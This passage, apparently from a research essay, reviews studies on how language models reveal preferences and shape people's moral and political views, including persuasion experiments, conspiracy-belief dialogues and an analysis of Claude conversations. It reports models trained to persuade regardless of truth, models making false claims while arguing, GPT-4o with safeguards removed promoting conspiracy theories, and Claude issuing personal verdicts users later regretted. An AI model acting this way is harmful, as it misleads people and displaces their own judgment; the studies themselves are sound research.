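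In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, all three details affected people's answers too. But people responded most to family ties (12 points) and least to spelled-out consequences (8 points), while the models on average responded most to consequences. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas didn't predict whether its answers would change on the same dilemmas as theirs. Initial agreement was also a poor predictor in the Shin-Kori simulation.

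Sauter and Schirmer could also raise or lower a model's sensitivity to these details by adjusting its internal activity while it answered. Whoever runs such a simulation could therefore decide how much a victim's suffering affects the result without changing the prompt.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

A researcher can test whether a model's preferences are consistent by checking whether they form a single ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500 outcomes such as receiving a coffee mug or physicists discovering a new particle. The researchers asked each model about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

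They then looked for numbers that would explain these choices. Their method gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which allows for some inconsistency from one occasion to the next. The predicted chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. For example, if $x$ has an average utility of 1.0, $y$ has 0.4, and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6 divided by 0.6. Since $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

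The numbers are then tested on choices that weren't used to fit them. For GPT-4o, they predicted these choices 92% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, preferences were circular in less than 1% of randomly sampled triples. The larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires, so that a 50% chance of $100 was worth about halfway between $100 and nothing.

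Nobody confronted the models with their contradictions, as experimenters have done with people, so these figures describe the consistency the models started with. Consistency also doesn't show that a model values anything, since a program that always chose the longer description would produce a perfectly consistent ranking. And a model gives up nothing by picking an answer, so its choices don't show whether it would do anything to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

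Larger models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues think the likely cause is that developers train their models on much of the same text. If so, agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than agreement between people who thought about a question separately.

Some of the consistent rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many units of one good a model would trade for another, and the implied exchange rates put a higher value on some groups' lives than on others', though the models' answers to direct questions contradicted this. A researcher could show a model both answers and see which one changes. Mazeika and colleagues instead tried to replace the rankings.

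### A simulated assembly as the target

Researchers wanted a model to have the preferences of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected members of the public deliberate together. They simulated the assembly by having a language model play citizens with profiles drawn from United States census data, and collected these citizens' preferences over pairs of outcomes. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose each outcome as often as the simulated assembly did. On test questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

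The experiment shows that developers can train a model toward a chosen set of preferences, and that the training carries over to questions outside the training set. No real citizens checked those preferences, however, so the experiment doesn't establish whether they are worth training toward. Jang and colleagues' personas differed from the Korean public by 31 percentage points on average, and their debates mostly ended at the position the model already leaned toward. If developers used a simulated assembly with the same faults, they would be training one model on another model's opinions and presenting those opinions as the public's considered judgment.

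### Priorities inferred from decisions

Later research has asked whether a model acts on consistent priorities when it has a decision to make. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models medical cases and had them diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they asked each model how likely the illness was. Let $p$ be that probability. If $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing an illness, and $c_{\text{defer}}$ the cost of deferring, the expected costs of the three options are

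$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_{\text{defer}}.$$

Suppose the probability of illness, $p$, is 0.2, and the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. Diagnosing the illness then has an expected loss of 0.8 and ruling it out has an expected loss of 2, so the model should defer. If it diagnoses the illness instead, these losses can't be its priorities. With enough decisions, researchers can estimate the losses that best fit the model's choices.

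The estimated costs accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions, so the models were partly consistent. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models to state their own priorities, the stated costs accounted for only 24% to 58%. Asking the model is therefore not enough to find out which values a simulation relies on.

Yamin and colleagues then added each model's earlier probability estimate to the prompt. Decisions became much more consistent, and one version of GPT-5 followed its estimated costs in every case. But the estimated costs also changed, because the models became less willing to defer. Full-information accounts assume that facts change what a person wants only by correcting their beliefs. Here, reminding a model of what it already believed changed how it weighed one kind of error against another.

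When the prompt stated how heavily to weigh each error, the models usually shifted in that direction, but often by too little or too much, and they sometimes shifted the wrong way. This is a problem for anyone who describes a person's values to a model and expects it to decide accordingly.

### Making reflective equilibrium precise

None of these experiments puts a model through Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. The philosophers Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of that process in 2021. It starts from a list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person has some initial commitments $C_0$, which are the sentences they accept at the beginning. At any later stage they have current commitments $C$ and a theory $T$, which is a set of principles. A score measures how good the combination is:

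$$Z(C, T) = w_A\,\text{Account}(C, T) + w_S\,\text{Systematicity}(T) + w_F\,\text{Faithfulness}(C, C_0).$$

*Account* is how well the principles fit the current commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles have many consequences. *Faithfulness* is how well the current commitments preserve the initial ones. The weights $w_A$, $w_S$ and $w_F$ add up to 1. The procedure picks the theory with the best score for the current commitments, then the commitments with the best score for that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes.

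In an invented example, someone thinks it is fine to lie to spare a friend's feelings, fine to lie to save a life, and wrong to lie for money. They could adopt the principle "never lie" and give up two of these judgments, or keep all three and adopt a longer principle that allows lies to protect somebody.

| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
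|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Lie only to protect somebody | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The person ends up condemning a lie that saves a life if systematicity gets more weight, but not if faithfulness does. Carlsmith said the facts leave this choice of weights open, and the formal model shows exactly how much depends on it.

Later versions added chance to the process, and other researchers have used simulations to study when the members of a group reach the same equilibrium. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, object that such models cover only very simple sets of beliefs and usually involve no learning. They propose a version for language models. It measures how well a set of answers hangs together by how likely the model finds them as a set:

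$$\text{coherence} = \log_2 p(a_1) + \log_2 p(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 p(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \dots$$

Each term is the model's probability for one answer, given the answers before it. To find a coherent set of answers, the procedure starts with some answer to every question, then repeatedly picks one question and has the model answer it again with all the other answers in view. The model tends to replace answers that fit badly with the rest. Qiu and colleagues show that debate between models can be an exact instance of this procedure.

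They developed the method to explain how models can become more accurate without anyone correcting them. They argue that the text the model learned from already contains the correction. They prove that, among methods of a certain type, favoring coherent answers gives the best guarantee against poor accuracy when the model's initial probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generated the true answers. A model trained on most of the internet approximates that process well on questions of arithmetic or geography, but on questions of value the text can supply at most what its writers happened to think.

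The theory also assumes that the total doesn't depend on the order of the questions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only approximately true of language models that read earlier answers in the prompt. Speaking order has large effects in moral debates, which suggests that the approximation can be poor.

### A coherent set of bad judgments

Suppose someone thinks landlords and employers may turn people away because of their religion, but hospitals may not. They could defend all three judgments by explaining what is special about hospitals. If they want one simple rule for every case, they can either let hospitals discriminate too or forbid discrimination everywhere. Both rules are consistent, but allowing discrimination everywhere changes one of the three judgments, while forbidding it changes two. A procedure that rewards staying close to the original judgments therefore favors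 letting hospitals turn patients away.

Qiu and colleagues' measure can have the same result. Suppose a model learned from text by people who mostly approved of such discrimination. It gives a probability of 0.5 to allowing it in all three cases, 0.2 to forbidding it in all three, and 0.05 to each of the six mixed sets of answers. The coherence scores are −1, about −2.3 and about −4.3, so the most coherent answer is to allow discrimination in all three cases. If most of the writers had disapproved, the most coherent answer would be to forbid it.

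Someone could object to the first result by asking what rule the person would accept if they didn't know their own religion, or by having them talk to a patient whom a hospital had turned away. These are good objections, but they appeal to impartiality and acquaintance, so a demand for consistency alone would not raise them.

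## Randomized experiments in which people deliberate with a model

Researchers can learn what people would want after reflection by having them talk a question over with a model, since a model reasoning by itself can only show its own tendencies. If the researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the model, the experiment also tests for path dependence, because a large difference between the groups afterwards must come from the version they talked to.

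### Twenty dilemmas and two advisers

Lyu, Kim and colleagues ran the clearest test of this kind in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026). They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and duties, and another to reason about which action has the best overall consequences. Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models and then gave their own verdict. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas again without a model. The results come from the 124 people who completed all three sessions.

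A count of verdicts would be hard to interpret, because someone who refuses to harm one person to save five may care deeply about the rule against harm or may just not care much about the five. Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation to measure the two inclinations separately. In ten of the dilemmas, causing harm breaks the rule but has the best overall outcome. In the other ten, a similar harm achieves too little to be worth it, so refusing both follows the rule and has the better outcome.

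Let $U$ be the probability that concern for outcomes determines a person's answer, and $D$ the probability that the rule against harm determines it when outcomes don't. The method assumes that

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{conflict}) = (1-U)D, \qquad P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{no conflict}) = U + (1-U)D.$$

Subtracting the left-hand probability from the right-hand one gives $U$, and dividing the left-hand one by $1-U$ then gives $D$.

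Suppose Ana refuses in 9 of the 10 dilemmas without a conflict and in 6 of the 10 with one. Her $U$ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her $D$ is 0.6 divided by 0.7, or about 0.86. Ben refuses in 6 of the dilemmas without a conflict and in 3 of those with one. His $U$ is also 0.3, but his $D$ is only about 0.43. They give outcomes the same weight, but Ana holds more firmly to the rule.

The table shows the average scores, which are standardized so that zero is about average for the study.

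| Model | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model raised the inclination it argued from by more than 0.8 and left the other roughly unchanged. After two weeks, 72% of the increase remained in the rule-based group and 81% in the outcome-based group.

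By most standards, these people had reflected. They worked through 20 cases, exchanged about 50 messages with the model on average, and reached each verdict themselves. Those who used the outcome-based model came to care more about consequences, and still did two weeks later. But people in the other half of the experiment, who started from the same place and put in the same effort, came to care more about rules. It would therefore be wrong to call the greater concern for consequences people's own reflected view. A researcher who had used only the outcome-based model could have reported it as the result of thinking carefully about moral dilemmas.

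People may still have a stable view that neither conversation reached. Most of us care about both rules and outcomes, and each model may have drawn attention to only one. To find out, researchers would need a group that talks to both models, half in each order. If the order made no difference, the views they ended up with would be a much better candidate for what these people think on reflection.

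Lyu and colleagues take the persistence as a sign that people internalized the arguments. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may simply have remembered their answers. New dilemmas would have been a harder test of whether they had internalized the arguments.

### From dilemmas to policies

A second study, with 274 American participants, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a model. Concern for outcomes was 0.61 higher than in the control group among people who talked with the outcome-based model, and 0.60 lower among those who talked with the rule-based one. This almost exactly matches the invented case in which two advisers produce opposite results, where the gap between the results is large and the average shift is zero.

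Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, none of which the models had discussed with them. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the rule-based model strengthened people's attachment to rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. The policies included abortion rights, the death penalty, mandatory vaccination and a near-total ban on private gun ownership, so the effect did not consistently favor the left or the right. The outcome-based model had no such effect on any policy, perhaps because people who agree that consequences matter can still disagree about what the consequences would be.

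Lyu and colleagues favor the explanation that people who focus on moral rules are especially reluctant to take part in something that might be wrong, and that voting for a change feels more like taking part than leaving things alone does. If so, describing every policy as new contributed to the result. Someone who votes against introducing abortion rights for this reason might also vote against repealing them.

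The evidence that moral inclinations affect views on policies is also weaker than the evidence that models affect inclinations. The experiment randomized which model people talked to, but not how strongly they were attached to rules afterwards, and people strongly attached to rules may oppose these policies for other reasons.

### Persuading voters

Much larger experiments have tested whether models can change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated their agreement again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation.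 Conversations were also 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

The researchers randomly assigned the model a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or concentrating on facts and evidence. Concentrating on facts worked best, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the individual participant added less than half a point on average. This fits slightly poorly with full-information accounts, which usually assume that different facts matter to different people.

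Many of the models' factual claims were wrong. Instructions and training that made a model more persuasive mostly made it less accurate too. For example, when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because a model trying to supply as many facts as possible runs out of good ones.

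Another study, led by Hause Lin and published in *Nature* in December 2025, directly compared models that argued for opposing sides. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Both models moved people 2–3 points toward their candidate on a 100-point scale, with a larger effect on people who had opposed that candidate. Lin's group found similar effects before elections in Canada and Poland. The effects were above 10 points for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, about which people presumably had weaker opinions.

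In all three countries, the models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although every model had instructions to stick to the facts. Two advisers can therefore differ in quality as well as in the side they take. If one persuades more people, it may do so because the model has better material for that side, not because people would favor that side on reflection.

### Why more claims persuade more people

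A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and earned bonuses for doing well. Models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

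The models' advantage came from the speed and length of their replies. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced almost 300 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited a model to replies of human length at human speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell to zero. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all kinds of persuaders, human and artificial, those who made more claims persuaded people more.

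Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for this. Each additional claim may strengthen the case a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. If either of the first two explanations is right, a conversation with a model gives people something like the information condition, at least when the claims are true, but if the third is right, the content of much of the information has no effect. We can't determine from the experiments which explanation is right.

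A little over a third of the effect in the 2025 experiments remained after a month, and little of the effect in the 2026 experiments lasted until the following autumn.

| Experiment | What changed | Delay | Share of the change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral inclinations | 2 weeks | 72–81% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Policy opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin's group | Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third |
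| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Policy opinions | 5–10 months | 14% |

The experiments differ too much to combine these figures into one curve. Still, the last row closely resembles the result of America in One Room, where four days of discussion among citizens had no lasting effect on policy opinions. The effects of the human persuaders were also no longer detectable by then, so the fading isn't specific to models.

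A change of opinion may mean more if people act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior as well as attitudes. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that conversations packed with information produce less political action than other kinds, and that effects on attitudes and on behavior can be unrelated. For example, someone might sign a petition after a conversation without becoming more convinced of its cause.

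### Conspiracy theories, where there is a fact of the matter

The strongest evidence that dialogue can inform people comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

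Later work has tried to establish whether the dialogues reduce belief because of the facts or because of their source. The Anti-Defamation League describes the factual content of the model's replies as the main cause. Seeing a machine as neutral might also help, but a 2025 study by Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the dialogues reduce belief even when people think they are talking to a human.

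Facts may have little effect without a conversation, though. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments on new theories, one about Donald Trump and one about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief was 7.0 and 7.5 points lower among people who talked to a model about their theory than among those who talked about something irrelevant, and 5.6 and 6.5 points lower than among those who read a list of information. Reading the list therefore lowered belief by only about one point.

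A list can't respond to a person's particular reasons, and it is easy to skim. But the benefit of conversation may depend on the subject. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages about controversial political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

All of these conversations pushed people toward the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Their participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale in the first three of their four studies.

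| Model | After arguments for the theory | After arguments against it | Average shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | +0.8 | 26 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | −0.5 | 25 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | −3.2 | 16 |

In the first two rows, the average shift is close to zero and the outcome depends almost entirely on the adviser, as it did with Lyu and colleagues' dilemmas. Here, though, researchers can tell which group ended up better off without deciding what anyone ought to value. In fact-checking, 91% of the participants' theories were rated false, so the people who came to doubt them had moved closer to the truth. Fact-checking can't show whether the people who came to care more about rules after discussing the dilemmas had learned something or been misled.

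The instruction to be accurate had an effect for the same reason. It made the arguments for a theory much weaker but left the arguments against it about as strong, so the gap narrowed and the average moved toward disbelief. Some of the change came from conversations in which the model abandoned its assigned side once it began to list accurate facts.

A similar instruction would probably have less effect on a question of value, where both sides often have true premises. For example, one adviser might say that lying breaks trust and another that some lies save lives, and both would be right.

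### When everyone moves toward the middle

People's views can converge because of which side researchers assign a chatbot to argue. In an experiment with 3,160 American voters, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) had a chatbot openly argue with some participants about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot argued for the payment with opponents and against it with supporters. Both groups moved toward the position it argued, and so toward each other. This doesn't show that they had discovered a shared view, because they might well have moved further apart if the chatbot had agreed with everyone.

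Other researchers have used models to help groups find common ground. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) proposed that such tools could help institutions, and eventually AI systems, follow the "will of humanity". They define this as the set of every person's considered preferences about the future, which need not agree. Making a decision from these preferences requires a rule for combining them, and Konya and colleagues take no position on which rule is right.

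The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and presents the one that does best in a simulated vote. The members then criticize that statement, and the system revises it. In experiments with over 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and participants' opinions moved closer together.

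Since the members see only what the system proposes, whoever built and trained it has some control over what they can agree on. In the town that was voting on whether to turn a car park into a playground, a system might propose, "The council should give children more space to play while protecting access for drivers." Nearly everyone could accept this, including people who would still vote on opposite sides. Another system might propose a playground on half of the site, which would commit those who accepted it to a specific plan. What each group converged on would therefore depend partly on which system drafted the proposal.

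Researchers could check for this by giving the same opinions to two systems from different developers and comparing both the statements and how the members would vote afterwards. They could also have some groups write their own statement. If the systems' statements differed in wording but led to the same votes, it would matter less who wrote the statement.

Some newer tools use an ordinary chatbot with written instructions instead of a specially trained system. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes one that gives voters information about candidates. The risks it lists include false statements, ideological bias and hidden influence, which the tool tries to limit through its instructions to the model. Outsiders can read such instructions more easily than they can inspect a model's training, but whoever runs the tool can also change them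 quickly, as Lyu and colleagues did to produce their two advisers.

### Three accounts of manipulation

These experiments don't show whether the participants were manipulated or just persuaded. Philosophers disagree about how manipulation differs from persuasion, and how the conversations are classified depends on whose account is used.

Many accounts of manipulation hold that it bypasses a person's reasoning. Franklin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein's version, in which influence is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The success of factual arguments counts against describing the models' persuasion this way, because a model that bypassed people's reasoning would have little need for evidence. But the participants were poor at judging the evidence. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate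 was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

People can reason well from false information, so being persuaded by it doesn't show that the models bypassed their judgment. It would be more worrying if people responded only to the number of arguments. A researcher could test this by giving some people twelve strong arguments and others twelve weak ones. If both sets were equally persuasive, it would be hard to say that reasoning had changed people's minds.

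Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have defended another account, in which manipulation is hidden influence. Franklin and colleagues report a related objection, that unconscious influence leaves people unable to understand correctly why they have a preference. Velez and colleagues tested how well hidden attempts at influence work. For eight weeks, some participants used an everyday chatbot that argued against their view on a basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The effect was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On a yes-or-no vote, those effects would be changes of 1 and 21 percentage points.

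The open chatbot's aim was obvious to people, and they still changed their minds. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Lin's group found the same with voters, who knew in advance that the model would try to persuade them. So models can have a large influence without hiding what they are doing.

However, the comparison doesn't show that concealment makes persuasion weaker, because four in ten people in the hidden condition never saw the chatbot mention a basic income, and when it did, its remarks were about a quarter as long as in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues also ran an experiment in which everyone had to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to present social media favorably to some people and to give others a balanced account. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This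 experiment isolates the effect of selecting facts better than the main one does, because both groups discussed the same subject and only the selection differed.

Knowing that an adviser is biased also doesn't tell people what the adviser has left out. Someone who talks to a pro-Harris chatbot knows which candidate it favors, but may not know that it skipped the best argument for Trump. If such omissions count as hidden influence, then most persuasion involves some hidden influence, even when its aim is open.

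Another approach is to examine the influencer instead of the person influenced. Harry Frankfurt described bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, and Michael Klenk has argued that manipulators are careless in a similar way about whether they are giving people good reasons. This is a good description of models trained to persuade. In one of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and sent that one regardless of whether it was true. This made open-source models' replies more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

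On this account, even the helpful conversations about conspiracy theories are open to question, because a model that argues against a theory on request may also argue for it. This is the worry behind Carlsmith's test of whether an orator could have persuaded people of anything. One could answer that the researchers chose the side and cared about the truth, even if the model would have argued either way. I find that answer convincing for chemtrails. It doesn't apply to Lyu and colleagues' models, because the researchers assigned rules or outcomes at random, with no view about which was correct.

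### What a study needs to control

Researchers can guard against all three kinds of manipulation without deciding which account is right. The most important control is to use advisers that argue opposite sides, and to check that each one does. In their last study, Costello and colleagues instructed four newer models to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 did so only 21% of the time and usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points instead of rising. That was a good outcome because the theories were mostly false, but if a model did the same on a moral question, people would seem to reach the same answer whichever adviser they had. A researcher who didn't read the conversations could then mistake the model's position for the participants' own.

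Researchers need to check the accuracy of individual claims, but this is not enough, because a model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations in which the arguments for a theory were most accurate. In the three studies with GPT-4o, these conversations still raised belief in the theory by 5 to 12 points. To catch such omissions, researchers could ask supporters of each side to read the other adviser's conversations and list what is missing, much as the committee behind a deliberative poll does with its briefing.

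Researchers should vary disclosure by telling only half the participants at the start that the adviser has a side to argue. The difference between the two groups shows how much of the effect depended on not knowing this. Researchers can tell everyone the rest afterwards, including what the adviser left out. They should measure opinions again and test memory of the facts after several months, since a two-week follow-up would have missed most of the fading in the political experiments.

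Endorsement is easy to measure badly. In Costello and colleagues' first study, asking people whether they liked the conversation would have given the wrong answer, because participants rated the model that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger.

In the same study, people who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the last study, the researchers also held a corrective conversation with people who had heard arguments against a theory. Their new doubts persisted even after they learned how those doubts had come about.

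People's willingness to speak up followed a similar pattern. Costello and colleagues had participants in that study write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for a theory, the share rose by less than 10 points with each of the four models, even though three of them had made people considerably more likely to believe it. Some people apparently came to believe a theory that they weren't prepared to support in public.

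A corrective conversation is itself an attempt to persuade, so it needs a comparison too. In Costello and colleagues' first study, the correction might have lowered belief in a theory even among people who had never heard the arguments for it. The problem is greater when there are no false claims to correct. People who came to care more about rules after talking to Lyu and colleagues' rule-based model could be told about the model's instructions and hear the best case for outcomes. Those who talked to the outcome-based model should also be told about its instructions and hear the best case for rules. If both groups stood by their new judgments, they would have endorsed different conclusions, and there would still be no single answer to what these people want on reflection.

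## Records of real conversations between people and chatbots

Lyu and colleagues chose which dilemmas their participants discussed and which side each model took. Outside experiments, people bring their own questions, often about their own lives, and can stop whenever they like. Records of these conversations show how often people let a model make a value judgment for them, and sometimes what they think of it afterwards.

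### Asking a chatbot who is in the right

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead someone away from the truth or from their own values. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the land is only scrub. It could also pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their position.

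People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. For value judgments, they looked for people handing moral questions over to the model. They rated the potential as none if Claude helped a user work out what they valued and offered several points of view, moderate if the user regularly asked for verdicts, such as whether they were a good person, and severe if the user said they trusted only Claude's ethical guidance.

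To protect users' privacy, language models analyzed the conversations in place of human readers. A small version of Claude removed conversations in which the issue hardly arises, such as requests for computer code. A larger version, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest and summarized groups of similar conversations. According to Anthropic, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments, 1 in 210 had moderate potential, and 1 in 70 had mild potential.

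The figure for severe cases is the least certain. When the researchers compared the model's grades with human ones, over 95% were within one level, which is a loose standard for counting rare cases. The reported rates imply about 7,100 moderate cases and 710 severe ones. If half of those 710 were really moderate, the model would have misgraded only about 5% of the moderate cases, and every error would still be within one level.

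About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Typically, a user asked whether they were wrong or whether their partner was manipulating them, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" or told the user to leave. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and seldom argued with them, so Claude didn't have to push them toward a view the way the models in the persuasion experiments did.

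A chatbot's verdict can also be right, and someone with an abusive partner might be grateful to have heard it. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so they grade value judgments by who makes them, not by whether they are correct. They compare the model's position to that of a doctor, who also has power over a patient's choices and may or may not serve the patient's interests. A full-information account, by contrast, could count a good adviser's verdict as an improvement if the person would have reached it with better information.

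### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues also graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated this way between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up in this whole sample with the share in two groups within it: conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, and conversations in which something the user wrote suggested that the distortion had happened.

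| What the conversation could distort | Ratings where there was potential | Ratings where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Higher | Higher |
| Value judgments | Higher | Lower |
| Actions | Higher | Lower |

The distorted actions were often messages that Claude had drafted and people had sent to a partner, an ex or a relative. They then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. In the December sample, about 270 conversations (roughly 0.018%) showed signs of a distorted action. The researchers found no signs of a distorted value judgment in that sample, but found some in the feedback sample.

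The table compares different conversations, not the same people at two times, so it doesn't show that people approved at first and changed their minds later. The researchers also counted expressions of regret as signs that a distortion had happened, so the low ratings in those conversations are unsurprising. The high ratings in the first group don't have that problem, and they suggest that many people like being given a verdict, although nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that helped them decide for themselves.

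In a much smaller study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people recorded their conversations with chatbots for two weeks and rated 71 of them twice, once at the time and again about 44 hours later. Some people revised a rating after trying the advice, and others after checking it or happening to read something related. One answer had seemed useful until the person tried to follow it. Most of these reasons would count as good ones under a full-information account, because the person had learned something in the meantime. However, eight people are too few to show how often approval fades.

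Regret is usually better evidence than approval, because people who object afterwards do so even though their new values give them a reason to approve. But people also regret reasonable decisions that turn out badly, and many of the messages led to rejection or a worse conflict. A person who wrote "it wasn't me" after their ex blocked them might have been proud of the same message if it had led to a reconciliation. Researchers could separate regret about a message from regret about its outcome by asking people, after they send it but before they get a reply, whether it expresses what they think.

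A lack of recorded regret is much weaker evidence. Suppose 1,000 people send messages that a chatbot drafted, 300 come to regret it, and 30 of those return to the same conversation to say so. The records will show regret in 3% of cases when the true figure is 30%. Other users never find out that anything went wrong. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs in conversation with Claude continued to express them, and such conversations received good ratings.

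People's approval of a conversation can change afterwards, but asking them later isn't enough to make their endorsement a good check. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment lowered their ratings because they learned that their television lacked a feature they needed. Someone who wrongly believes that the neighbors are spying on them may not have learned otherwise a year later, and may still approve of the conversation.

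### Supporting, reframing and resisting people's values

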